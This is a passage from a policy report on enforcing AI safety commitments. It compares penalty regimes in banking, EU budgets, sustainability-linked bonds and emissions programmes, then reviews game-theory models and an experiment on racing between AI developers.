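| Sustainability-linked bonds | A company misses a target by the date in the bond | A rise in the interest rate | No official; the contract sets the rise |
| US sulphur dioxide programme | A plant emits more than its allowances cover | A charge per excess ton and the surrender of later allowances | Almost nobody; the charge is due without a demand |

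### US bank capital rules

In 1991 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined how regulators had handled troubled banks. Its report, *Bank Supervision*, found that regulators could and should have acted more forcefully in 37 of 72 cases. GAO proposed tripwires that would require regulators to act when a bank engaged in specific unsafe practices.

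Congress adopted a version of this idea the same year, called Prompt Corrective Action, but tied the compulsory steps mainly to capital. The table shows the main ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its assets, counting riskier assets more heavily. A bank also drops a category if it falls short on either of two other ratios.

| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | What follows |
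|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10 percent or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalized | 8 percent or more | Limits on some unstable kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalized | Less than 8 percent | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Less than 6 percent | Tighter restrictions, which can include dismissing directors |
| Critically undercapitalized | A separate test: tangible equity of 2 percent of total assets or less | Regulators generally have to close the bank within 90 days |

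The financial crisis was the schedule's first serious test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed the 569 banks that fell into the bottom three categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and 223 were still short of capital or on the regulators' list of problem banks at the end of the period. Another 46 dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund. The remaining 30, about 5 percent, were still open and out of trouble.

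The schedule's main purpose was to protect the insurance fund, but all 270 banks that failed after entering the bottom three categories cost the fund money. Their median loss was 27.7 percent of assets. Another 25 banks failed without entering those categories, and their median loss was 29.1 percent. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition before they failed, the schedule appeared to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but this difference was not statistically significant.

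GAO's main explanation is that capital is a late indicator. A bank's loans can go bad well before the losses reduce its capital. At the end of 2007, bad loans and repossessed property made up 3.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1 percent at healthy ones. By the time capital fell below the threshold, there was often little left to save. Nearly half of the failing banks spent two quarters or less in the bottom categories before they collapsed, and 40 percent of the 270 skipped the mildest of those categories. A review by the Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's internal watchdog, found that regulators had applied the rules appropriately, but it also pointed to inherent limits in a framework based on capital.

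GAO checked 252 failed banks and found that regulators had put 82.5 percent of them on a watch list within two years of failure, typically about 21 months beforehand. But the listing did not oblige regulators to act. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. That share fell to about 22 percent among later failures, which suggests that regulators learned from the early ones.

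These results probably understate what the schedule achieved. Regulators told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay well above the thresholds, and a bank that stayed sound for this reason would not appear among the 569. They also said the 90-day rule helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to wait.

An earlier trigger would also restrict banks that were going to survive. GAO built a statistical model that also used earnings, bad loans and other indicators. For early 2008, it estimated an average 20 percent chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without triggering the schedule, compared with about 3 percent for healthy banks. That is a useful warning, but a rule that restricted every bank with a 20 percent chance of failure would restrict about four banks that survived the year for each one that failed.

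The same weakness reappeared in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank collapsed. Both had strong capital measures in 2022, according to GAO. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that Silicon Valley Bank's assets nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021. Examiners had raised concerns about its risk management for years. The Federal Reserve started an informal enforcement action in July 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. The Fed's procedures told examiners to consider the number of unresolved problems but set no threshold. Officials told GAO that this discretion let them respond to each bank's circumstances. GAO asked Congress to add mandatory triggers based on indicators other than capital, but Congress had not acted by February 2026.

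An AI schedule could easily repeat this mistake. If penalties depended on the number of serious incidents, they would begin only after a developer's protections had failed.

A bank that triggers the schedule is also usually weak, and the restrictions are meant to rescue it or limit the cost of its failure. A developer that misses a safety milestone may be ahead of its competitors, so restrictions would have to slow down a company with plenty of money and strong reasons to continue.

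### EU budget rules

The EU's excessive deficit procedure applies when a government's budget deficit exceeds 3 percent of GDP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, recommends each step, but the Council of ministers from the member states makes the main decisions. It first recommends corrections and sets a deadline. If the government's response is inadequate, the Council can give formal notice and eventually impose sanctions.

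This arrangement has a conflict of interest, because a minister who votes to punish another country may later be asking for leniency. For this reason, *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, an academic analysis of the procedure, argues that governments are not neutral judges.

France and Germany tested the procedure in 2003. After their deadlines had passed, the Commission recommended that the Council find their efforts inadequate and give them notice. On 25 November the proposal failed to win the required majority. The ministers instead suspended both procedures and issued new recommendations based on France and Germany's own commitments. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, warned that the decision carried "serious dangers" for the credibility of the rules.

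The Commission sued and won in part. The European Court of Justice ruled that the Council had acted unlawfully when it made the suspension depend on the two countries' own promises and rewrote its recommendations without a proposal from the Commission (*Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04*, 2004). The court annulled both measures but held that the failed vote was not a decision anyone could challenge. Ministers therefore could not replace the procedure with an agreement of their own, but they could still stop it by declining to vote for the next step. Germany's finance ministry welcomed the ruling. "There is no automatism in the deficit procedures," its spokesperson told DW (*Germany Welcomes Court Ruling*, 2004).

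A 2011 regulation made part of the process automatic for countries that use the euro. Once the Council found that a country had taken no effective action, the Commission had to recommend a fine, normally 0.2 percent of the previous year's GDP. The Council made that finding about Spain and Portugal on 12 July 2016. Spain had missed its targets and, according to the Council of the European Union (2016), had relaxed its budget policy in 2015.

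Neither country paid a fine. The European Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016) explains that the Council's finding legally obliged the Commission to propose a fine, but the rules allowed it to recommend cancelling the fine, which it did on 27 July. The Council agreed in August, less than a month after its finding.

*Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017) shows how much discretion the Council of the European Union still had. Portugal's fine would have been €358.7 million. The Council found no exceptional economic circumstances that justified reducing it. It also rejected Portugal's claim that paying would make the deficit harder to correct, because the fine was small enough to be compatible with the correction. It cancelled the fine anyway, citing Portugal's earlier budget cuts, its economic reforms and its new promises.

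Portugal in effect escaped a fine for missing an earlier target by making those promises. One of them was to improve the 2017 budget by an extra 0.25 percent of GDP, or about €450 million at the 2015 level of GDP. This was more than the fine, so the threat may have been useful. However, it only raised the planned improvement to the 0.6 percent that the Council had already recommended in July.

Leniency may have made economic sense. Between 2010 and 2014 Portugal had reduced its deficit, excluding one-off items, by more than 5 percent of GDP. The Council also moved both countries to the next stage of the procedure and set new deadlines. Agence Europe's *Council cancels all financial penalties against Spain and Portugal* gives these as the end of 2016 for Portugal and the end of 2018 for Spain. Politics also mattered. The Local reported that the Commission feared provoking more hostility to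 the EU just after Britain voted to leave. France and Italy argued for flexibility, while Germany, which had benefited from it in 2003, defended the rules.

An AI developer would normally answer to a regulator, not to its rivals, but the same conflict could arise if developers judged each other's compliance, for example at the regular meetings that the White House Accord's signatories have agreed to hold. Delay would also do more harm in AI, where a two-year extension like Spain's could outlast the whole takeoff period.

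### Sustainability-linked bonds

The interest rate on a sustainability-linked bond depends on whether the borrower meets an environmental or social target. If the borrower misses the target, the rate usually goes up. The Italian energy company Enel issued the first such bond in 2019, according to S&P Global (2023). The penalty is part of the debt contract, so no official has to decide whether the company deserves it.

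When a company misses a target on a sustainability-linked bond, the interest rate it pays rises only slightly. Greece's Public Power Corporation missed a target in 2022 on €775 million of these bonds, and its rate rose by 50 basis points (half a percentage point), which costs it about €4 million a year. Enel's rate rose by 25 basis points.

Enel had promised to emit no more than 148 grams of greenhouse gases per kilowatt-hour of electricity by the end of 2023, according to WBCSD, a business group for sustainable development. Enel missed the target, and the interest rate rose on ten of its sustainability-linked bonds. IPE, a publication for institutional investors, put these at roughly a third of the €29.5 billion that Enel had borrowed in this way. Euromoney's *An issuer missing its targets means that SLBs work* reported an estimate, made before the miss, that the increase would cost Enel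 about $27 million a year on $10.8 billion of debt.

Enel had also linked several loans to the same target, including a €13.5 billion credit facility. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the rate on its loans would rise by only 5 basis points. Even if Enel borrowed the whole €13.5 billion, the increase would cost it less than €7 million a year. This rise was the first known such penalty on a sustainability-linked loan, although there may have been others because the loan market is so opaque.

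The timing of a target matters almost as much as the size of the interest rate increase for missing it. One of Enel's bonds raised €1 billion and matures in June 2027. A 25-basis-point increase costs €2.5 million a year, or about €8.7 million if it runs from the end of 2023 until the bond matures. If the target date had been the end of 2026, the same increase would have cost just over €1 million. A borrower can therefore weaken the penalty by choosing a late target date, without changing the advertised increase.

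Such a penalty probably doesn't change much. Leung (2024), an energy finance analyst, called the possible extra interest insignificant to Enel's finances and noted that the company was scaling back its plans for renewable energy. IPE reported one investor's concern that such events could weaken companies' motivation to meet their targets. Enel's case can't settle the question, because nobody knows how much the company would have emitted without the bonds.

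Enel also had an excuse. Before the miss, Josephine Richardson of the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, a research group, argued that the company would not be to blame, telling IPE that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had left European governments unwilling to switch to gas. She also praised Enel for choosing targets it was not certain to meet. A regulator might have granted an exemption, but the contract raised the rate regardless of fault.

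Bondholders who receive the extra interest have a reason to insist on it, which makes them more reliable enforcers than an investor who might waive a condition to protect a company's share price. But they can also profit from a missed target, so they have less reason to prevent one. After Enel announced the increase, one of the affected bonds outperformed a comparable Enel bond with no link to the target, according to Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*.

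The rate increase would have to be much larger for an AI developer. A company with $10 billion of such debt would pay an extra $25 million a year after an increase of 25 basis points. In the three-step illustration, the developer gained $1 billion by missing a milestone. To cancel that gain within a year, the rate would have to rise by 10 percentage points, 40 times as much as Enel's did. Probably few lenders would want a borrower's payments to rise that much when it might already be in trouble.

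### The US sulphur dioxide programme

The Acid Rain Program limits the sulphur dioxide that power plants emit. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) caps the total number of allowances, and a plant needs one for each ton it emits. Plants can buy, sell or save allowances. After each year, the EPA compares every plant's emissions with its allowances.

A plant without enough allowances to cover its emissions pays a fixed charge for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation. The charge was $3,152 in 2006, according to EPA's *Acid Rain Program Annual Reconciliation Fact Sheet*, and is about $5,200 for 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025). The owners must pay "without demand", under the regulation reproduced in J. J. Keller's *72.9 Standard requirements*, and propose a plan to offset the excess. The plant also gives up allowances to cover the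 excess. Paying does not protect the owners from other legal penalties for the same breach, according to J. J. Keller's *Part 77 Excess Emissions* (2025).

The combination of a charge and a later surrender is what makes the penalty effective. Suppose a plant is one ton short. It can buy an allowance now at price P₀, or it can break the rule, pay the charge F and give up an allowance later that is worth P₁. Ignoring interest, breaking the rule is cheaper only if:

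P₀ − P₁ > F

With a charge of $5,200, a breach would have saved the plant money only if the price of an allowance fell by more than $5,200 before the plant had to give one up. If allowances cost a hypothetical $200 in both years, compliance would cost $200 and a breach would cost $5,400, the charge plus the allowance. If the charge had instead replaced the allowance, it would have been a price for polluting, and plants would have paid it whenever allowances cost more.

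The programme also has a great advantage in detecting breaches, because large coal plants have instruments in their smokestacks that record emissions continuously. If data are missing, the agency deducts allowances for the plant's estimated emissions during the gap, under rules reproduced by J. J. Keller. A plant therefore can't avoid the obligation by switching off a monitor, although the estimates have to be high enough that it wouldn't gain from doing so.

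EPA's *Progress Report* (2023) found that every facility in the Acid Rain Program held enough allowances to cover its emissions in 2022, as did every facility in the agency's six newer programmes of similar design. The report describes past compliance as exceptionally high.

The penalty may not be the only reason plants complied. A plant that emits too much can comply by buying allowances from another plant, which is easy when allowances are plentiful and cheap. AI safety work has no such market. A cleaner plant can make up for a dirtier one because one ton of sulphur dioxide is much like another, but a developer can't make up for an untested model by paying a rival to test its own more thoroughly.

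Compute is more like sulphur dioxide, because auditors can count it. A limit on capability research could require a developer that exceeded its allocation to pay a charge and give up compute in the next quarter. The amount given up would have to account for growth in the developer's compute. If that compute doubled every six months, it would grow by about 41 percent in a quarter (√2 ≈ 1.41), so a developer that used 1,000 chip-hours too many would have to give up about 1,410 in the next quarter to lose the same share of its total. Auditors could also apply the rule on missing data by treating any unlogged computing as capability research. No AI law or agreement described here works this way.

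### Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, also required countries to repay excess emissions later, but Canada left before its debt was due. Canada had promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level over 2008 to 2012, according to the Toronto Star's *Hitting Bottom* (2011). The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *The Treaty Compliance Challenge* explains that a country that missed its target had to give up 1.3 tons in the next period for each excess ton and could lose access to emissions trading. Canada gave notice on 15 December 2011, and the United Nations' *Canada* (2011) records that its withdrawal would take effect exactly a year later, 16 days before the period ended. In a statement that Maclean's published in *Canada out of Kyoto*, the environment minister, Peter Kent, argued that leaving would save $14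 billion and that the treaty could not work without the United States and China. But Poplawski-Stephens points out that the $14 billion was the cost of buying enough emissions reductions to comply. Canada could have stayed, missed the target and carried the debt forward with the extra 30 percent. The IPCC (2007), the UN's climate science panel, cited research showing that a country could postpone repayment forever, so Canada might never have repaid the debt. The penalty may not have been decisive, because Kent said the withdrawal only formalized a policy dating from 2006.

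### Automatic steps, timely indicators and penalty size

Penalties were most reliable where nobody had to vote for them. Enel's interest rate rose under the terms of its contracts, and a power plant owes its charge even if nobody sends a bill. The EU's 2011 reform was less effective because it made proposing a fine automatic but let ministers cancel the fine. Drafters of an AI penalty schedule should therefore focus most on the last decision before a penalty takes effect. If a panel can stop a severe penalty, its members should not come from companies that might face the same one.

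The automatic penalties were also the ones that cost the least. An extra $27 million a year was too small to threaten Enel, so no government had a reason to intervene. The closest precedent for a severe step with little discretion is the closure of failing banks, where the 90-day rule does seem to have helped. But some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks were more likely than small ones to receive financial help or extra time. Officials would probably treat a frontier AI developer like a large bank.

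An automatic penalty also needs an indicator that moves early and that the party can control. Bank capital changed too late to give early warning, and Enel's emissions depended partly on a war. Sulphur dioxide readings had neither problem. In AI, overdue security work, gaps in compute records and refusals to admit an evaluator would all appear early and are largely within a developer's control. These signs justify only a mild response, but the bank record supports making it compulsory, since examiners who were free to wait often did.

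Making a penalty smaller doesn't guarantee that officials will impose it. Officials may avoid very severe penalties because they seem excessive, but the Council cancelled Portugal's fine even though it had described the fine as small. Who decides whether to impose a penalty can matter more than the amount. The sulphur dioxide rules also show that a penalty can be added to the original duty instead of replacing it.

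The sulphur dioxide programme and the Kyoto Protocol both deducted a party's excess emissions from its later allowances. The programme also fined plants immediately, and a plant could not leave while it was still operating. Kyoto had no immediate fine, and a party could leave with a year's notice. An AI agreement that defers part of a penalty would need a deposit to cover the deferred part, and a party would have to keep owing it after withdrawing.

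The four cases chosen here cannot show which feature determined the outcomes, because the regimes differ in many ways. The sulphur dioxide programme had good monitors, a large penalty and a cheap way to comply, and any of these might explain its success. The most detailed records also concern parties that missed their targets, since there is little record of parties that complied because of the threat. None of the regimes involved competitors racing for a lead that might become permanent.

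## Whether commitments hold between competing developers

A developer that slows down for safety pays for the whole delay but shares the benefit with its rivals. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of three developers $300 billion, and any one of them could make it one percentage point less likely by accepting a delay that costs $5 billion. The lower risk is worth $3 billion to each developer, or $9 billion to all three, but the one that slows is $2 billion worse off. If all three slowed, the risk would fall by three percentage points and each would be $4 billion better off. But a developer that raced while the other two slowed would be $6 billion better off.

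No law or agreement described in this report limits how fast developers may build stronger AI systems, so nobody has seen whether such a limit would hold. The evidence comes from formal models and one experiment with paid volunteers.

### When two firms race and when they slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. Their September 2026 model has two firms. Each can choose any speed between zero (a pause) and one (full speed), and can change it at any time. The model has five main assumptions:

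- A firm's capability is the total of its past development. The higher of the two capabilities is the frontier.
- A safety threshold rises at a constant speed, g, which is slower than full-speed development. It represents the state of safety research or of institutions, and neither firm can affect it.
- There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the safety threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any moment, and the danger may grow with the distance.
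- A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm was ahead.
- Until then, a firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, equal progress benefits both.

If both firms pace, moving exactly along the safety threshold, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no danger. If both race, their profits grow at α − β until a disaster occurs. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their growth. A firm that slows while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α, because the rival does not slow in return.

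These two amounts are the model's cut-offs. Fudenberg and Koh compare them with the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, possibly rising, danger. They then look for equilibria, outcomes in which neither firm would gain by changing its own plan:

- Below the lower cut-off, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level at the safety threshold can't keep pacing forever.
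- Between the cut-offs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above the upper cut-off, pacing is an equilibrium but permanent racing isn't. A firm with a small lead would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did.

The table shows how safety progress can move a market through all three. It uses profit rates from the paper's illustrations (α = 2 and β = 1) and an invented hazard of 0.45 whenever the frontier is above the safety threshold.

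| Speed of safety progress | Lower cut-off | Upper cut-off | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Only racing |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Only pacing |

Greater danger also favours pacing, because a disaster would destroy the firms' own profits. Patience favours pacing too if the danger grows with distance from the safety threshold, because a patient firm cares more about the larger risks later in the race. A developer that doubts the danger, or that will fail unless it releases a model soon, is therefore less likely to restrain itself voluntarily. When the danger rises in proportion to the distance from the threshold, racing remains possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as capability.

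Between the cut-offs, both firms would generally earn more if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing, while the rival races throughout. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. A commitment could help most in this range, because the firms would want to keep it if they could both start pacing at the same time.

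Commitments may also have to start early. Under the paper's pacing strategy, a leader whose capability is already far above the safety threshold keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to the danger in the meantime.

### Renewed racing as a punishment

Firms can sustain pacing with a grim trigger, a strategy in which both firms pace until one races, after which both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the danger never exceeds the upper cut-off, firms can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each always does at least as well from it as from mutual racing. The threat is credible because racing is then the best response to a rival that races.

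However, carrying out the threat hurts the firm that kept its promise as much as the one that broke it. With the figures in the middle row of the table and a discount rate of 3, which the paper also uses, mutual racing makes each firm worth about 2 percent less than pacing would.

The model's basic version also assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately and without error. A real verifier can make mistakes, and under a grim trigger, one false finding of a violation could start a permanent race. At least one such finding becomes likely when reviewers check several developers over several years.

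When the effective hazard is below the lower cut-off, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing by threatening each other. If they also discount the future heavily enough and start level at the safety threshold, perpetual racing is the only equilibrium whatever threats they make, so restraint would need an outside enforcer.

Even where firms can cooperate, their most profitable arrangement may not be the safest. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some conditions, both firms can earn more by taking turns developing above the safety threshold than by pacing. An agreement that developers write for themselves might therefore permit more danger than the public would accept.

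### Why hidden models make restraint harder

Developers use their newest AI systems internally before releasing them. A second version of the model represents this with a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it. A firm sees its rival's progress only after the lag.

A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead of (1 − g) times the length of the lag before its rival notices. If the rival then races too, both move at the same speed and the lead becomes permanent. The cheating firm earns higher profits until a disaster occurs, so the threat of a race deters it less.

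Pacing fails at any lag if the danger is below the lower cut-off, and can survive any lag if the danger is above the upper one. If the danger is between the two and always stays below the upper cut-off, pacing can last only when the lag is short enough.

The longest tolerable lag can be very sensitive to the hazard. With the figures in the middle row of the table and a discount rate of 3, raising the hazard from 0.45 to 0.6 makes that lag about five times as long. When pacing is only slightly more profitable than racing, even brief secrecy can undermine pacing.

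Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR. This would shorten the lag before rivals learn of that progress only if the evaluator could tell them quickly. An evaluator that took three months to report, as METR did with Anthropic, would still leave a three-month lag, however good its access. A short, prompt notice that a developer had exceeded an agreed limit might do more to sustain restraint than a thorough report published later.

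### Three labs competing for a prize

Gan quantifies the race with a November 2026 model of three labs, using the takeoff scenario described earlier. Each lab chooses a constant share of its compute to use for capability research. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

If there is no catastrophe, the labs compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving early improves a lab's chances but doesn't guarantee a win, because customers can switch to a later model. A lab that arrives a year before both its rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

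A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), κ is the contest sensitivity (7.5 percent a month), and π is the prize's share of industry value (one half). The formula gives 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, so each month of delay requires a reduction in total hazard of about 0.083. (A total hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.) If one rule bound every lab, a month of delay would not change any lab's chance of winning the prize, and the labs together would accept it for a reduction of only 0.0025.

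| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |
| The best common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7 percent | 30 months | 47 percent |

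The racing row is an assumption, because Gan chose the contest sensitivity so that racing labs would put half their compute into capability research, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario. The model can therefore show what might make labs race that fast, but it is not independent evidence that they will.

The common rule is chosen to maximise the labs' combined expected profits. It leaves out customers' losses from waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. A regulator might also be unable to wait nearly six years. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47 percent.

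It is uncertain how much of the danger comes from competition for the prize. Removing that competition before labs take full account of the danger they create would close 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it afterward would close only 39 percent. Averaging the results for the two orders gives 65 percent when the starting chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, and 44 percent when it is 25 percent.

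Gan also examines an ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, publication would be less effective because labs release findings late and keep some research private. It would also help foreign rivals.

### When one lab slows alone

When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down much less. If one lab cuts its capability research from 50 percent of compute to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only to 35 percent. The table compares unilateral restraint with a rule that sets the same research share for all three labs.

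| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had the restrained lab's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 percent | 35 percent | 57 percent | 6 percent |
| 5 percent | 44 percent | 65 percent | 40 percent |
| 10 percent | 46 percent | 68 percent | 52 percent |

In each case, the lab that slows alone reduces risk by less than a third as much as the common rule would. It still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 7 to 18 percentage points, which is a large benefit if the model is even roughly right. But the lab gives up much of its chance of winning the prize. Gan finds that, for small changes, its rivals slow down too if the prize is large compared with the labs' other value, and speed up if it is smaller.

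The labs can also offset extra safety work by doing more capability research. When every lab has to put 25 percent of its compute into safety research instead of 5 percent, racing labs put all the rest into capability research, raising its share from 50 to 75 percent. This leaves no compute for serving customers, whose payments the model ignores. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under a common rule with the same safety share. A real developer needs revenue, so it would probably speed up less.

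More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of research produced 25 percent more knowledge and the labs kept their original speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs would respond by racing faster, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

Gan concludes from these results that the White House Accord won't slow the race. It leaves each lab free to choose its research share, so each gains as much as before from speeding up. The Accord's audits could still reduce the danger by getting labs to do more or better safety work, but the model doesn't measure how well the monitoring would work. Turning the Accord into law would make its audits binding but still leave the speed of development to each lab.

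In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold either, because each lab would gain by breaking it. That result depends partly on the assumption that labs choose one research share for the whole takeoff period, so they can't watch for a breach and respond, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms can. If takeoff lasted 18 months and reports came every three months, real developers would have about six chances to respond, so restraint might be easier to sustain than the model implies. It would still be hard, because a developer that secretly broke an equal limit would gain a head start until someone noticed.

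Gan also acknowledges that the model leaves out service revenue and changes in strategy over time, and that it treats compute growth as independent of the labs' decisions. The model cannot reproduce the assumed racing speed at any contest sensitivity if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent.

A binding agreement between labs would also raise questions under competition law, because rivals would be agreeing to delay better products. US Justice Department guidance allows officials to weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying joint ventures and standards. Gan argues for distinguishing safety and pacing standards from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. A government rule wouldn't require the labs to make such an agreement.

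### An experiment with paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a simplified race. Each participant played a technology company competing against one other company. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338.

In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose safe development and 2 if both chose unsafe development. If only one chose unsafe development, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

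The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. For a player who always chose it, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The prize made even one unsafe choice very tempting. In a game of nine rounds, which was the average length, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 units each. If one of them made a single unsafe choice, that player would win the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent group, the player's risk of a setback would be only 10 percent, so they could expect about 99 units.

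From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent in each of the others. The researchers had predicted that raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent would make people choose more safely, but it made no detectable difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either.

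The main result, that participants who fell behind chose unsafe development more often, came from a later exploratory analysis, and the evidence for it is weak. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis didn't account for players' first choices (p = 0.113). In a simpler version of the analysis, players who were ahead chose unsafe development slightly more often, if anything.

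The rival's previous move was a much stronger predictor. In the simpler analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one. This result was also exploratory, and the design can't establish that one player's choice caused the other's.

The experiment's rules may also have encouraged players who were behind to take risks, because only winners and tied players could suffer a setback from doing so. In a real catastrophe the losers would suffer too, which would give a developer that is behind more reason for caution. People playing for a few pounds also may not behave like company boards.

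### When sanctions help and when they go too far

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread when players copy those who do well. *To regulate or not* (2019) applied it to an AI race between players who always follow safety precautions and players who never do. Precautions reduce safe players' payoffs and limit their speed to 1. Unsafe players avoid that loss and move at a higher speed, s, but each may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains.

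When the race is short and the prize is large, the outcome depends on the chance of disaster and on s, the speed of unsafe players relative to safe ones. If the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/s, unsafe development spreads and leaves the players better off as a group. If it is above 1 − 1/(3s), safe development spreads without help. Players choose unsafe development when safety would be better for the group only if the chance is between these values. If unsafe players are one and a half times as fast, this range runs from about 33 to 78 percent.

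*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds players who punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, which also slows the punisher. When both lose the same amount of speed, and the loss is enough to stop the unsafe player completely, safe behaviour gains the advantage throughout the middle range, but the punisher also stops.

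A milder form of reciprocity, in which a player starts safely and then copies the rival's previous move, doesn't make safe outcomes more common in this model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the threat to match a rival's speed can sustain pacing. One likely reason is that in a short race for a large prize, copying a rival's unsafe move doesn't take away the rival's head start.

Sanctions can also do harm when the chance of disaster is low, because punishing every unsafe player suppresses innovation that would have benefited the group, especially if punishment sets the punisher back little and the rival a lot. Han and colleagues found that rewarding safe players with extra speed avoids this problem and, in several scenarios, produces safe choices and faster development. A regulator could in theory punish only when the danger is high enough, but it may not know the level of danger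 early in a technology's development.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes that two players be able to agree in advance to develop safely. Only players who break the agreement face a sanction, so those who never agreed can take risks openly. Either a rival who has kept the agreement or an outside institution can impose the sanction. Players who would keep such an agreement develop unsafely if their rival doesn't sign, much as a release clause allows.

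According to a later summary in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), this arrangement greatly reduces unsafe behaviour in the middle range without suppressing useful risks. Punishment by rivals also suffers because some players sign and develop safely but leave the punishing to others. An outside institution avoids this problem.

These results apply less well to catastrophic risks. In these models, a disaster takes away only the risk-taker's gains, so the calculation of what is best for the group leaves out harm to others. If a failure at one developer could hurt everyone, far fewer risks would be worth taking, and failing to punish developers that refuse to sign would be much more dangerous.

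### Implications for a consequence schedule

None of these papers models a schedule of rising penalties for missed milestones, so applying them to one takes some inference.

A release clause resembles a grim trigger, because developers respond to a breach by loosening their own safeguards or speeding up. This harms the developers that kept their commitments and increases the danger for everyone. They may therefore hesitate to retaliate, and a rival that expects this has less reason to comply. A penalty that slows only the developer that missed its milestone avoids this harm, but it needs an enforcer that isn't a competitor. An outside enforcer can also restore the lost compute once the developer meets the milestone, whereas retaliation under a grim trigger is permanent.

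The penalty must also offset the advantage of arriving first. Using Gan's value for contest sensitivity, a three-month head start over two otherwise equal rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33.3 to about 38.5 percent. If the prize is worth $200 billion, the head start is worth about $10 billion. If an enforcer punishes half of all misses, the deterrence condition requires a penalty of about $21 billion, nearly 15 times the maximum fine under Article 101 for a company with $47 billion in annual revenue. This calculation does not include the extra danger that the lab creates for itself.

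A fine also leaves the head start intact, unless the developer has to cut research to pay it. Losing compute reduces the head start if the other developers don't lose the same share.

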